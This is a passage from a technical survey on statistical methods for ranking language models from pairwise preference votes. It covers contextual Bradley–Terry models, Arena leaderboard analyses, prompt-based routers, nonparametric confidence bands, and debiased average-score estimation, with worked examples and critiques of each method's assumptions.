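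The guarantees for these models hold as the number of items, n, grows. With a few features and a limited range of scores, the largest error shrinks at the same rate as in the plain model. The errors approach a normal distribution even with one vote per compared pair, if the number of opponents per item is well above (log n)². Testing a feature's coefficient takes more data. The average number of votes per pair, including pairs with no votes, has to be well above log n.

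*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) lets the scores change over time by dividing the data into periods and fitting a separate version of Fan, Hou and Yu's model to each. On a leaderboard, a break between periods could result from a change in a language model or in what visitors ask.

### Features that differ between the two sides

Some features of an item can change from one comparison to the next, such as the length of a language model's answer or a tennis player's age on the day of a match. Dong and colleagues add these features to the scores, with one shared coefficient per feature. Arena's style control has the same form.

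They tested the approach on 136,935 professional tennis matches between 1,803 players, using four curves to describe how ability varies with age. Adding four coefficients raised the log-likelihood per match from −0.603 to −0.594, a gain of more than 1,000 over all the matches. The estimated effect of age peaked at about 24.

Dong and colleagues prove that all the estimated scores and coefficients approach their true values as the list grows, provided the comparison graph is well enough connected and the features vary in a way that fixed scores can't reproduce. They leave confidence intervals to later work, because the estimates are biased and would probably need a correction first. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) also attaches features to each comparison, generalising home advantage in sport.

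Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, also drop the logistic curve. They let an unknown curve convert the score gap, adjusted for features, into a probability. They prove that the estimates approach the true values, with normally distributed errors, as the list grows with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. But they need one continuous feature that varies widely enough to outweigh any score gap and any noise. Answer length is continuous, but a difference in length, however large, probably wouldn't make voters always choose a useless answer.

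The word "semiparametric" doesn't always imply an unknown curve or the use of features. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) uses it for a way of analysing the plain Bradley–Terry model, which has fixed scores, by treating each score in turn as the target and the others as nuisance quantities.

### Why a prompt feature cancels out

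None of these models can use a feature of the prompt directly, because both language models answer the same prompt. If x is the prompt's length and γ is a shared coefficient, the log-odds that A beats B are

(θ_A + γx) − (θ_B + γx) = θ_A − θ_B

The prompt's length cancels out because it is the same for both items. Song and colleagues exclude such features from the start by requiring every feature to change sign when the two items swap places. A feature with the same value for both items can meet this requirement only if that value is zero.

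A prompt feature affects the comparison only if each language model has its own coefficient:

(θ_A + γ_A x) − (θ_B + γ_B x) = (θ_A − θ_B) + (γ_A − γ_B)x

A's lead now changes with length whenever γ_A and γ_B differ. Each language model on the list adds one coefficient per feature. Dong and colleagues' proof assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the list grows, so it doesn't apply here.

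### The linear contextual model

Avelar Menendez and colleagues use this idea to rank language models at a given prompt. The score of language model i is

θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + β₁ᵢx₁ + … + β_dᵢx_d

The intercept β₀ᵢ is language model i's score when every feature is zero. Adding the same amount to every language model's intercept, or to every language model's coefficient for a given feature, changes no probability. The normalisation therefore requires the intercepts to sum to zero across language models, and likewise the coefficients of each feature. With M language models and d features, that leaves (M − 1)(d + 1) free parameters.

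In the earlier example, A wins 70% of the votes against B on code and 40% on everything else. If x is 1 for code and 0 otherwise, the intercepts are −0.20 for A and 0.20 for B, and the code coefficients are 0.63 and −0.63. A trails by 0.41 on other prompts and leads by 0.85 on code. With a single yes-or-no feature, the formula is equivalent to two separate Bradley–Terry fits. With several features, it also assumes that their effects add up, which reduces the number of parameters. Ten tags can combine in 1,024 ways, so separate fits for ten language models would need 9,216 parameters, while the linear formula needs 99.

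Avelar Menendez and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The comparison graph is connected.
- The prompts vary enough to separate the effects of the features.
- The features and the score gaps are bounded.
- The average information per vote approaches a limit that pins down every coefficient, given the normalisation.

As printed, the condition on variety can't hold. It requires the data matrix to have full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. But each feature enters a comparison with a plus sign for one language model and a minus sign for the other, so its columns always add up to zero. The theorem still holds, because the condition on information already provides what the proof requires.

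That condition also protects the contextual model from the worst error of the pooled fit. In an earlier example, voters compared A with C only on code and B with C only on prose, and the pooled fit gave A a false lead of 482 points over B. The contextual model has no unique solution for these votes, because A was never compared on prose and B was never compared on code.

Under these assumptions, with the number of language models and features fixed and the number of votes L growing,

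√L × (estimated coefficients − true coefficients) → N(0, (P Ī P)†)

Ī is the limiting information per vote, P is the matrix that enforces the normalisation, and † denotes a pseudoinverse, which exists even though P removes some directions. The guarantee is of the same kind as the older one for fixed lists, but it covers more coefficients.

To get rank sets at a chosen prompt x, an analyst first fits all the coefficients by maximum likelihood and estimates their covariance matrix with a bootstrap. The analyst then computes the score difference at x, with its standard error, for every pair of language models. Mogstad and colleagues' construction turns these differences into marginal or simultaneous rank sets, as it does for fixed scores.

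### Ranking by prompt length

Avelar Menendez and colleagues first applied the method to five older language models from an Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes. The only feature was the prompt's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives some of the resulting 95% simultaneous rank sets.

| | 0–13 tokens | 14–87 tokens | 131–239 tokens | 470–973 tokens | 1,127 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
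| GPT-4-1106 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 2–3 | 2 | 2–3 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2–4 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Vicuna-7b | 5 | 5 | 2–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The estimated scores alone would be misleading here. They rank Vicuna-7b last on short prompts but first on every prompt longer than 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process in full. Its rank set at those lengths runs from 1 to 5, so the estimates don't establish that it ranks first.

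The sets widen because the method extrapolates a straight line. The standard error of a lead is smallest near the average prompt length and grows with the distance from it. If prompts average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the standard error of A's lead over B is 0.05 at the average, then it is about 0.50 at 1,100 tokens. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also show that, as prompts get longer, the intercepts stop mattering and the order depends only on the length coefficients. Those coefficients did not differ clearly for any pair, so every set eventually runs from 1 to 5.

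This makes the test weak evidence that length affects the ranking. A single fixed ranking, the order of the table's rows from GPT-4-1106 down to Vicuna-7b, is consistent with the rank sets at every reported length. An overall likelihood-ratio test comparing this fit with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit could still detect an effect that the separate intervals miss. If length made no difference, twice the gain in log-likelihood would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty.

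In a formula that is linear in tokens, lengthening a prompt from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens changes the score as much as lengthening it from 0 to 100. The logarithm of length would be at least as reasonable, and it would give different predictions for long prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that their framework also allows curves, such as polynomials and splines, which require more coefficients.

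### Ranking by category tags

Their larger test used ten language models from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes, in which each prompt can have any of ten tags. The table shows five of the tags and five of the language models. Each cell gives the estimated rank on a prompt with only that tag, followed by the 95% marginal rank set.

| | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving | Math |
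|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 [1, 4] | 3 [2, 7] | 3 [2, 9] | 3 [1, 8] | 3 [1, 7] |
| Grok-4 | 5 [3, 8] | 1 [1, 2] | 1 [1, 1] | 9 [6, 10] | 2 [1, 7] |
| Qwen-Max | 1 [1, 4] | 4 [2, 9] | 10 [6, 10] | 2 [1, 8] | 1 [1, 7] |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 [1, 8] | 7 [2, 9] | 5 [2, 9] | 4 [1, 8] | 4 [1, 7] |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 [9, 10] | 10 [10, 10] | 8 [2, 10] | 8 [1, 10] | 9 [7, 10] |

Grok-4 is the most striking case, with first place on specificity and a set of 6 to 10 on problem solving. But most of the sets are too wide to be informative. Across the ten tags and ten language models, the average set covers almost seven of the ten positions, and only two of the 100 sets contain a single rank. Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as robust generalists because both have estimated ranks in the top five for every tag. However, their sets often extend to rank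 8 or 9, so the votes don't rule out poor results on some tags.

A shortage of votes probably explains much of the width. Jung and colleagues counted 53 language models in what appears to be the same dataset. If the votes were spread evenly over those models, only about 4,400 would be between two of these ten. Dropping ties would leave about 3,200 votes for estimating 99 coefficients. Popular language models have more votes than an even spread would give them, but not enough to determine most of the order.

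Each set also has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so up to about five of the 100 could be wrong. For two tags chosen in advance, Grok-4's non-overlapping sets would justify at least 90% confidence that its rank differs between them. The evidence is weaker when someone picks a contrast from the table because it is the largest.

#### What the formula assumes about tags

The votes often don't directly measure rank on prompts with exactly one tag. For example, one prompt in the dataset asks for brand names that combine Lego with writing résumés, and it is tagged with domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy. If few prompts are tagged only with specificity, the formula has to estimate the rank for that tag alone from prompts with several tags.

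Suppose that prompts can be tagged for creativity, specificity, both or neither. A beats B in 50% of votes on prompts with neither tag, 60% on prompts tagged only for creativity, and 70% on prompts with both tags. No prompt is tagged only for specificity. The linear formula predicts that A would win 61% of votes on such a prompt. The true figure could be 40%, and the error would be undetectable from the votes because the formula fits all three observed rates perfectly. More votes on these three kinds of prompt would only narrow the interval around 61%.

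Combinations of tags raise the same question. Avelar Menendez and colleagues computed ranks for a complex coding prompt with six tags (code, complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real world and technical accuracy). Grok-4 came last, with a rank set of {10}, although it wasn't last on any of the six tags alone. The arithmetic of the model explains how this can happen:

score with six tags = sum of the six single-tag scores − 5 × intercept

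Grok-4 ranks third by intercept, and the formula subtracts that intercept five times. Grok-4 may really be poor at complex coding, or the effects of the tags may not be additive. Fitting Bradley–Terry to only the prompts with these six tags would test this directly, if there are enough such prompts. The rank sets for this combination were narrower than those for a combination of four creative tags. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest this may be because there is more data on complex coding, or because voters find it easier to tell the answers apart.

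They also treat the ranking with all tags set to zero, which describes only prompts with no tags, as a ranking of overall preferences, and read its wide sets as uncertainty about those preferences. A pooled fit to the same votes would give a much more precise ranking, because it estimates nine numbers instead of 99.

If the linear formula is wrong, the estimates approach the closest linear formula, but the limit theorem doesn't cover that case because its proof assumes the formula gives the right probability on every prompt. We can test the formula by adding products of tags and checking whether the fit improves, but only for tag combinations that occur in the data.

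A linear model can also understate the effect of the features. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses the same formula to rank recommendation algorithms, with dataset features in place of prompt features. It warns that when some algorithms are clearly stronger than others, the fit tends to collapse to the overall ranking, with almost no effect from the features.

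#### What the coverage covers

The analysis splits multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treats them as independent, although the turns of one conversation share a voter and a pair of language models. If three turns always led to the same verdict, counting them as three votes would make the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.7. Resampling whole conversations in the bootstrap would largely fix this. Dropping ties is less of a concern, because the remaining votes still follow the same contextual model if Davidson's model of ties holds on each prompt.

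The 95% guarantee of the simultaneous sets covers the ranks of all the language models at one value of x, but not at all values of x at once. It therefore falls below 95% for someone who scans the whole table of lengths for a place where the order changes. Scheffé's method, a standard correction, gives intervals that hold at every x. For one pair of language models, it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.45 with one feature and to 4.4 with ten. The guarantee at a single x is the right one for a buyer with one kind of prompt in mind, provided that the buyer chooses x before looking at the results.

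### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

A handful of tags leaves out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, by Frick and colleagues, instead uses a language model that takes the prompt itself as input and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each language model being ranked.

The method starts with a small language model that already follows instructions and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has one output per ranked language model. This is close to the linear contextual model, except that the network computes the features x from the text, and training adjusts those features along with the coefficients.

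Training minimises the average over all votes of

−ln P(the observed outcome, given the prompt and the pair)

For a simple win, this probability is the logistic function of the winner's score at that prompt minus the loser's. A vote adds 0.22 to the total if the network had given the winner an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it had given the winner a 20% chance. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit maximises the same likelihood.

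The network takes only the prompt as input, whereas a reward model scores a particular answer. The network can therefore rank language models on a new prompt before any of them has responded, but its ranking can't account for one of them happening to give a bad answer.

#### Ties and bad answers

Frick and colleagues also developed a version that uses Arena's ties and "both are bad" votes. It extends the Rao–Kupper model by adding an imaginary bad competitor with a strength of 1. Writing π for strengths at the given prompt and ν for the tie parameter, which also depends on the prompt,

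P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B + 1)

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + π_A + π_B)

and ties take the rest. If both strengths are 4 and ν is 1.5, each language model wins 36% of the time, 16% of votes are ties and 11% are "both are bad". If both strengths fall to 1, the "both are bad" share rises to 33%. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, dividing both strengths by four would change nothing. Here the scores have a meaningful zero, so they carry some information about how good the answers are as well as which is better.

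#### Predicting votes

Frick and colleagues trained networks of 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 language models, and tested them on 41,507 other votes between 34 language models. Larger networks and more training votes both improved the predictions. The best network improved on the pooled scores by several times as much as the pooled scores improved on giving every outcome the same probability.

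Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with ranking. The reported losses are all above 1.1 per vote, whereas guessing evenly between two outcomes gives a loss of only 0.69, so the test evidently includes ties and "both are bad" votes. A network could reduce its loss partly by recognising prompts that are too easy or too hard for all the models. A test on decisive votes alone would show how much the prompt helps predict the winner.

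Another test averaged the network's predictions over a sample of prompts from one category and compared the result with a Bradley–Terry fit to votes from that category. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to match the fit about as closely as the available votes allowed, whereas an ordinary fit needs thousands. The network had already been trained on 1.5 million votes, so it needs fewer prompts only for categories that resemble its training data. Because errors on single prompts can cancel out in an average, the result only weakly supports the network's scores on single prompts, although Frick and colleagues take it as support for those too.

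#### Choosing a language model for each prompt

The most convincing evidence comes from live use. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four routers on Arena and collected 8,616 comparisons. Each router sent every prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score. All four scored above the best single language model they could use, an experimental version of Gemini, which scored 1,364. The highest-scoring router, based on a network with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 1,389 and took first place.

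A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of decisive votes. If each router had a quarter of the comparisons, the standard error of its score would be at least 7 points. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the 1.5-billion-parameter version may have beaten the larger ones by chance. The advantage was bigger when each system was judged on its weakest category of prompts, where the best router led the best single language model by 51 points. The largest router's choices were also sensible, with 31% of mathematics prompts going to OpenAI's o1 and 37% of creative writing prompts to Gemini.

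The routers could also work within a budget. For each prompt, the probabilities of using each language model are chosen to maximise the average win rate against a set of opponents while keeping the expected cost within a limit. If a strong language model costs 5 units and wins 60% of the time, and a cheap one costs 1 unit and wins 50%, a budget of 3 units means using each half the time, for a win rate of 55%. Frick and colleagues prove that the same probabilities give the router the highest Bradley–Terry score possible within the budget at that prompt. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds at that prompt, and they warn that cycles in preferences would invalidate the result. As they state the problem, the limit applies to each prompt separately, so money saved on easy prompts can't be spent on hard ones.

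The method also worked outside Arena, on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with answers that a program can check. The router with 7 billion parameters scored 59.3, higher than any single language model it could choose from. This suggests that the router's choices weren't based only on style, even though it had learned to predict people's votes.

#### Uncertainty about single prompts

The confidence intervals in these results are for Arena scores, which come from thousands of votes. The network gives each language model a single number for each prompt, with no standard error. Avelar Menendez and colleagues' limit theorem doesn't provide one, because it assumes fixed features and the network learned its features from the same votes. The ordinary formulas for intervals can fail with such a flexible fit.

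The scores on a single prompt are also hard to check, because most prompts receive only one vote. We can check groups of predictions, for example by seeing whether language models win about 70% of the votes in which the network gives them a 70% chance. A network can pass that test and still be wrong on many individual prompts, just as the pooled scores can.

Errors in the scores matter for routing because the router picks the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose ten language models are equally good on a prompt, and each estimated score has an independent standard error of 0.3. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.46 on average, which is enough to make a 50% chance of winning look like 61%. Frick and colleagues give a procedure for predicting a router's Arena score before deployment. The procedure treats the estimated scores as the true ones, so it will tend to overestimate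 the router's score.

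## Ranking without a fixed formula for prompt effects

The linear contextual model gives confidence sets for ranks at a chosen prompt, but these sets can be misleading if the effect of prompts on scores is not linear. Prompt-to-Leaderboard can learn more complicated effects, but its scores have no standard errors. Several recent methods try to combine flexible prompt effects with valid measures of uncertainty. Statisticians call such methods nonparametric, a word that has three meanings in work on ranking.

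### Three meanings of "nonparametric"

The strongly transitive models that Shah and colleagues studied don't use a curve to convert score differences into probabilities, but they still give each pair of language models a single winning probability for all prompts.

Another approach keeps the logistic curve but lets each language model's score vary with the prompt in almost any way. The Bradley–Terry model still holds on any one prompt x, where the log-odds that model i beats model j are θᵢ(x) − θⱼ(x). Wang and colleagues use score functions of this kind.

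Frauen and colleagues assume no scores at all. They start with the probability that each language model beats each of the others on each prompt, then choose which summary of those probabilities to estimate. These summaries still make sense when preferences form a cycle on a single prompt, a pattern that free score functions can't reproduce.

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) adds the output of a neural network to each item's fixed score, using the same network for every item. If the input describes only the prompt, the network adds the same amount to every language model's score, so its output cancels out when two models are compared, as a term with a shared linear coefficient does. However flexible the network is, the ranking can change with the prompt only if the input also describes the language model. Larger models could then gain on longer prompts, for example.

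### Borrowing votes from similar prompts

Most prompts receive a single vote, so we can't fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. Wang and colleagues also use the votes on similar prompts, with more weight on the closest ones. They describe each prompt by d numbers between 0 and 1. To estimate the scores at a prompt x, they give a vote on another prompt X a weight proportional to

K((X₁ − x₁)/h) × … × K((X_d − x_d)/h)

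and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted votes, with a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. K is a kernel, a function that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. One suitable choice is K(u) = 1 − u² for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The bandwidth h determines how far away a prompt can be and still count.

With one feature, a target of x = 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.2, a vote at 0.5 has weight 1, a vote at 0.6 has weight 0.75, and votes more than 0.2 away from the target have none. If the nearby votes on A and B have a total weight of 50, and votes for A account for 35 of it, A's estimated lead is ln(35/15) = 0.85 before the penalty.

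A large bandwidth mixes prompts on which the scores differ, and in the extreme it gives back the pooled fit. A small bandwidth leaves too few votes. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest error, over all language models and all prompts, is with high probability at most a constant times about

h² + √(log n / (npLhᵈ))

Here n is again the number of language models, p the chance that a pair enters the comparison graph, and L the number of votes per compared pair. The first term is the bias from using votes on other prompts. The second is random error, which grows as h shrinks because the number of nearby votes is proportional to hᵈ.

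The proof assumes that scores change smoothly with the features and that prompts cover the whole domain without gaps. Text may not meet either condition, because scores may jump when a prompt starts to ask for code, and real prompts tend to cluster by topic.

### Claims about every prompt in a domain

A buyer might want to know whether A is better than B on every legal prompt, not just on one. Wang and colleagues construct a confidence band that should contain all the score functions over all prompts in the domain. They use a multiplier bootstrap, as Fan and colleagues do for fixed scores. To simulate the error in a score at prompt x, they multiply each vote's residual (its outcome minus its fitted probability) by a random number, add up the results using the kernel weights, and divide by the information in the votes near x. In each simulation, they take the largest error over prompts as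 well as over language models. The half-width of a 95% band is the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below.

A computer can't check infinitely many prompts, so the proof replaces the domain with a fine grid and shows that the difference is negligible. Such a grid is practical with two or three features, but with 16 features, even two points per feature give 65,536 combinations.

The band has the same width at every prompt, so scarce votes in one part of the domain can widen it everywhere. It also accounts only for random error, not for smoothing bias. The theorem permits the bandwidth that minimises total error, at which the bias is about as large as the random error. The usual precaution is to choose a smaller bandwidth, which makes the band wider but better centred.

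#### Testing for a lead on every prompt

To test whether A beats B on every prompt in the domain, the method finds the prompt where A's estimated lead is smallest. It accepts the claim if that lead exceeds a margin, which is the 95th percentile of the largest simulated error in the lead. For example, if A's estimated lead ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, the method accepts the claim when the margin is 0.3 but not when it is 0.5.

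This margin is larger than necessary for testing one pair. If A does not lead at some prompt, the test can wrongly conclude that A leads at every prompt only if it overestimates A's lead at that one. An ordinary one-sided test, which requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors, already limits that risk to 5%. Requiring A to pass the ordinary test at every prompt would therefore be enough, however many prompts the domain contains.

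The top-K test similarly compares A's estimated score on each prompt with the (K + 1)th-highest score, which may belong to different language models on different prompts. A passes if its smallest lead across the prompts exceeds the margin for A's lead over any rival. Wang and colleagues prove that both tests have at most a 5% chance of making a false claim in large samples, and that they will almost certainly detect a lead that is big enough on every prompt.

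### Confidence diagrams

A confidence diagram shows the results for all pairs of language models. An arrow connects two models if the votes establish that one is better than the other on every prompt, and the diagram omits arrows that other arrows already imply. The method tests the pairs in rounds with shrinking margins, like Mogstad and colleagues' stepwise method for fixed scores.

Many complete orders may be compatible with the arrows. Wang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, these orders include the true one at least 95% of the time.

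That theorem assumes one true order for the whole domain, which doesn't exist if A is better on code and B is better on prose. The arrows still have a clear meaning, since each represents a lead on every prompt. When all the arrows are correct, the true order at every prompt is compatible with the diagram, even though the order changes from prompt to prompt.

A missing arrow could mean either that A and B swap places within the domain or that there are too few votes to show that A always leads. To show that they swap places, we need one prompt where A is clearly ahead and another where B is. A simultaneous band for their score difference could provide that evidence.

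#### Simulated votes

Wang and colleagues first tested the method with three features. The estimates became more accurate as they added language models, compared pairs or votes. The 90% bands contained the true scores almost everywhere, but in one case the true score was slightly above the band where two of the features were close to 1. Smoothing bias may explain this, because a prompt in a corner of the domain has neighbours on only one side. If the score rises towards the corner, the average of the neighbours' scores is too low.

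Wang and colleagues then simulated 20 language models, with 100 votes on each of about a fifth of the pairs. In one example, the diagram put the best model alone at the top, seven models on a second level and 12 on a third. They took this to mean that the second-level models could rank anywhere from 2 to 8 and the third-level models anywhere from 9 to 20. That follows only if every model on one level has an established lead over every model on the level below. If the votes establish only that A is better than C and B is better than D, A and B share the upper level, but A could still rank below D.

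In 50 repetitions, the possible ranks clustered around the true ones. Wang and colleagues show this in a heat map but don't report how often the whole order was compatible with the diagram.

Both sets of simulations used score functions that keep the language models in the same order on every prompt. In the second set, model i has the value i × (e^s + 1), where s is the sum of the three features. If these values are strengths, the odds of i over j are i to j on every prompt, so preferences don't depend on the prompt. The simulations therefore don't test the case where two score functions cross, which is the case that makes a contextual model necessary.

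#### Medical questions

The test on real language models used questions on anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology and medical genetics from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4 judged answers from five older language models, with 100 comparisons for each selected pair. An embedding model turned each question into 1,536 numbers, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 16.

GPT-4o mini did best in all four subjects and LLaMA-1 did worst overall. The order of the other models varied by subject. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 were ahead of Alpaca in anatomy and clinical knowledge, but Alpaca did well in college biology and GPT-3.5 did especially well in medical genetics.

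A separate Bradley–Terry fit for each subject could also have found these differences between subjects, so the results don't show that the 16 features were useful within a subject. Wang and colleagues could have used MMLU's answer key to check the diagrams against each model's accuracy, but they don't report doing so.

The sample is also far from the conditions of the theory. The theorem limits the error in the band's coverage to a constant times a negative power of n, which is reassuring only when n is large, and here n is 5. Each pair had a 50% chance of selection, so a typical subject would have only five of the ten possible pairs and about 500 comparisons. The graph of selected pairs would be disconnected 29% of the time. The penalty would still produce scores in that case, but the votes couldn't determine the gap between the separate groups.

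### How many votes the features cost

With the best bandwidth, the error shrinks as n^(−2/(d + 4)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of votes. The table compares this rate with the rate for fixed scores.

| Prompt features | Power of the number of votes | Increase in votes needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed scores) | −1/2 | 4 times |
| 1 | −2/5 | 5.7 times |
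| 3 | −2/7 | 11 times |
| 16 | −1/10 | 1,024 times |

With 16 features, halving the error obtained with 500 comparisons would take more than half a million comparisons. A different kernel wouldn't improve this rate, which is the best possible in the worst case if we know only that the scores are twice differentiable.

A prompt has few close neighbours in a space with many dimensions. If prompts are spread evenly over 16 features, a box that contains 10% of them must cover 87% of the range of every feature. The prompts treated as similar then differ widely, and the estimate is close to one that pools all prompts. The problem may be smaller for real embeddings, because they are not spread evenly and the scores may depend on only a few directions.

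A wide bandwidth also makes it more important that prompts be independent of which pairs voters compare, as Wang and colleagues require. With a narrow bandwidth, a violation does little harm as long as each pair has enough votes near x, because only votes on similar prompts count. A wide bandwidth brings back the pooled fit's error of ranking one of two equal models above the other because they met a rival on different prompts. Prompts and pairs are not independent on Arena, where the mix of prompts changes as language models join and leave.

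*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* uses a neural network, citing the inefficiency of kernels and splines in high dimensions. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) replaces the smoothness assumption with a low-rank one. It arranges the scores in a multidimensional table (a tensor) and assumes that a few underlying patterns generate all the entries. Votes on one kind of prompt can then improve estimates for another, even if the two are not close. The benefit depends on whether a few patterns are enough to describe the scores.

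### Average leads over a domain

Someone choosing one language model for a whole domain may need to know only which is better there on average. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, keep the logistic curve and free score functions but estimate

the average over all prompts of D(x) × (θ_A(x) − θ_B(x))

where D(x) is 1 if the prompt is in the domain and 0 if it isn't. A positive value means that A has the higher average score there. As in the earlier example where A wins rarely but by a lot, it doesn't mean that A wins most of the votes.

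Averages are easier to estimate than whole functions because errors on individual prompts can cancel out. But a flexible fit may be wrong in the same direction on many prompts, so Zhang and colleagues add a correction based on the residuals. They can fit the scores with a neural network or another machine-learning method, without assuming the scores are linear or smooth in the features. The fit must, however, become accurate quickly enough as votes accumulate.

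The correction to A's lead over C can use votes on other pairs. If voters have compared A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the correction divides each link's residual by P(1 − P), to convert it into units of score, and adds the two results. If voters also compare A with C, and all three pairs are evenly matched and have the same number of votes, the direct evidence gets a weight of 2/3 and the route through B gets 1/3, just as electric current would divide between the two routes. Zhang and colleagues derive the weights from a random walk on the comparison graph that is more likely to follow links with more information, and prove that no other weights give a smaller variance in large samples.

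They extend the method to many pairs and domains at once, while limiting the chance of making even one false claim. They also cover the case where the target users ask different questions from the people who voted. If the votes come from questions about sport in general but the users ask mostly about one sport, the method gives more weight to votes on questions like theirs.

### Scores defined by preference probabilities

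Frauen and colleagues define their target without assuming the logistic curve. Let μ(x) be the table of outcome probabilities for all pairs at prompt x, and let F be a function, chosen by the analyst, that turns such a table into one score per language model. The generalised average ranking scores are

θ = average over prompts of F(μ(x))

Depending on the choice of F, these can be Borda scores, rank centrality scores or Bradley–Terry projection scores. Rank centrality scores are the long-run shares of time that a random walker spends on each item. The Bradley–Terry projection takes the log-odds for every pair at x and finds the scores, summing to zero, whose differences are closest to those log-odds in squared error. Each item's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of items.

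For log-odds, the projection keeps the part of the preferences that scores can explain and drops the cycle, as in the earlier split. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct at x, the projection returns its scores exactly. Otherwise, the projection still has a definite value that doesn't depend on how often voters compared each pair.

The projection can also remove a constant advantage for the first answer by averaging the log-odds from the two presentation orders. In the earlier example where coming first doubles an item's odds, this gives the correct odds of 4 to 1, while averaging the win rates did not.

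An analyst can also design a new score for a particular purpose. Frauen and colleagues suggest one that counts only clear wins, and another equal to a language model's lowest win probability against any other model. Their theorem requires F to be differentiable, so both would need to be smoothed.

#### Correcting the fitted probabilities

The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, fits the outcome probabilities with any machine-learning method and applies F to the results. Frauen and colleagues add a correction to it:

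estimate = average over prompts of [ F(μ̂(x)) + Σ over pairs of (S / π̂(x)) × J × (Y − μ̂(x)) ]

For each pair, S is 1 if the pair received a vote on that prompt and 0 otherwise. Y is the outcome, μ̂(x) is the fitted probability of that outcome, and π̂(x) is the estimated probability that the pair receives a vote. J is the rate at which the scores change when the pair's probability changes. An unexpected outcome therefore moves the estimate further if the pair rarely gets votes or if the scores depend heavily on the pair's probability.

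For example, suppose half of all prompts are code and half are prose, and A beats B 70% of the time on code and 40% on prose. A's true average win rate is 55%. Voters judge this pair on 20% of code prompts but 5% of prose prompts, so 80% of the votes are on code and A wins 64% of all votes. A poorly fitted model that ignores the topic would predict 64% for every prompt. A does 6 points better than predicted on code and 24 points worse on prose. Dividing by the selection probabilities gives the two topics equal weight, so the correction is half of 6 minus half of 24, or −9 points, which lowers the estimate to 55%.

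Each prompt's correction uses a model fitted to other parts of the data, so that overfitting doesn't make the residuals too small. Frauen and colleagues prove that the corrected estimates are approximately normal in large samples and have the smallest possible variance. Their result gives a covariance matrix for the scores, which could be used directly in Mogstad and colleagues' procedure for rank sets.

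The theorem assumes that the errors in both the fitted outcome probabilities and the fitted selection probabilities shrink faster than the number of prompts to the power −1/4. Kernel smoothing of twice-differentiable functions meets this condition only with fewer than four features, by the rate in the table above. Other methods can meet it with more features, but only if the true probabilities have a simpler structure that the method can exploit. Averaging over prompts therefore reduces the problem of many features but doesn't remove it.

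Borda scores are an exception if the platform records its own selection probabilities. Because a Borda score is a simple average of win probabilities, the correction then removes the fit's bias even if the fit improves slowly, as in the example with code and prose.

#### Coverage in simulations

Frauen and colleagues simulated votes on three items, with wins, losses and ties, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows how often the 95% simultaneous intervals contained the true scores.

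| Target | Estimate | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Borda | Corrected | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry | Plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Corrected | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | Corrected | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The plug-in intervals fail because they are computed as if the fitted probabilities were known. The correction fixes most of this and also cuts the estimation error for the Bradley–Terry target by about 60%. However, coverage for that target averages 88% over the three sample sizes, a shortfall too large to be chance. Log-odds change quickly when a probability is near 0 or 1, so small errors in the fit may matter more for this target than for the others.

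The settings were also favourable. The main text mentions five features, but the table of settings lists two. If there were only two, fitting was easier than it would be with a detailed description of real prompts.

#### When assuming Bradley–Terry helps

Another simulation tested what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Frauen and colleagues added a cycle of adjustable strength to the preferences among four items, then compared the plug-in projection, the corrected projection, and a restricted version that assumes the Bradley–Terry model at every prompt. The restricted version was the most accurate when there was no cycle, because it could use votes on each pair to help estimate preferences for the other pairs. The corrected projection did better once the cycle was strong enough.

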